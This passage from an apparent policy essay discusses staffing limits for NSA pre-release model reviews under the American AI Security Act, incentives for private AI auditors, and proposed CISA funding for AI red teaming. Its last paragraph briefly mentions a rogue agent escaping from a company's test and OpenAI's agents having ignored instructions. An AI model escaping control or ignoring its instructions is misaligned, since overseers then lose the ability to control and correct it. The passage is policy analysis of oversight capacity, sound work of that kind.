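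Regulators also need enough staff to finish reviews on time. Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, introduced the American AI Security Act with Mike Lawler, a New York Republican. The bill would require developers to give the National Security Agency access to certain models before release. The agency would have 30 days to review a model, with a possible 30-day extension, and its recommendations would generally be binding. But the developer could release the model if the government did not finish in time.

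If each review occupied ten specialists for the full 60 days, an office with 20 specialists could complete about 12 reviews a year. If developers submitted 20 models, they could release about eight without a finished review. Gottheimer himself said that outside testing organizations lack the capacity and security clearances to replace government reviewers.

A requirement would probably create demand for better tests, as supporters of rules could argue, because companies would pay auditors to develop them. But those companies would want tests that were cheap and easy to pass, and auditors would have reason to keep their methods private. Publicly funded researchers have less reason to design such tests or hide their methods, which is a strong argument for including research money in an audit law, as Congress did in its oil spill legislation.

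### Safety sold as security

Safety-related work can get money more easily when legislators present it as security, as with CISA, the federal cybersecurity agency. Senate appropriators proposed about $2.68 billion for CISA in 2027, about $77 million more than in 2026. That increase is nearly eight times CAISI's appropriation. The appropriators also proposed more than $60 million to fill critical positions at CISA.

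Within that budget, appropriators would reserve at least $5 million for AI-assisted security testing. The work includes penetration testing and red teaming, in which specialists look for weaknesses in a system by attacking it with its owner's permission. It would help civilian agencies protect the AI systems they use and defend against attackers who use AI.

The proposed increase for CISA fits the national-security legibility explanation better than the explanations based on jobs or concentrated benefits. CISA already has an account, and legislators can point to the hospitals, water systems and electric grids it helps protect. But the increase is small, about 3 percent, and was only a proposal at the end of November.

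The $5 million is also an imperfect substitute for safety research. It could help an agency find the weakness a rogue agent would exploit, whether the agent came from a foreign government or escaped from an American company's test. But CISA's testers would study the security of government networks, so they would have little reason to investigate why OpenAI's agents had ignored instructions.
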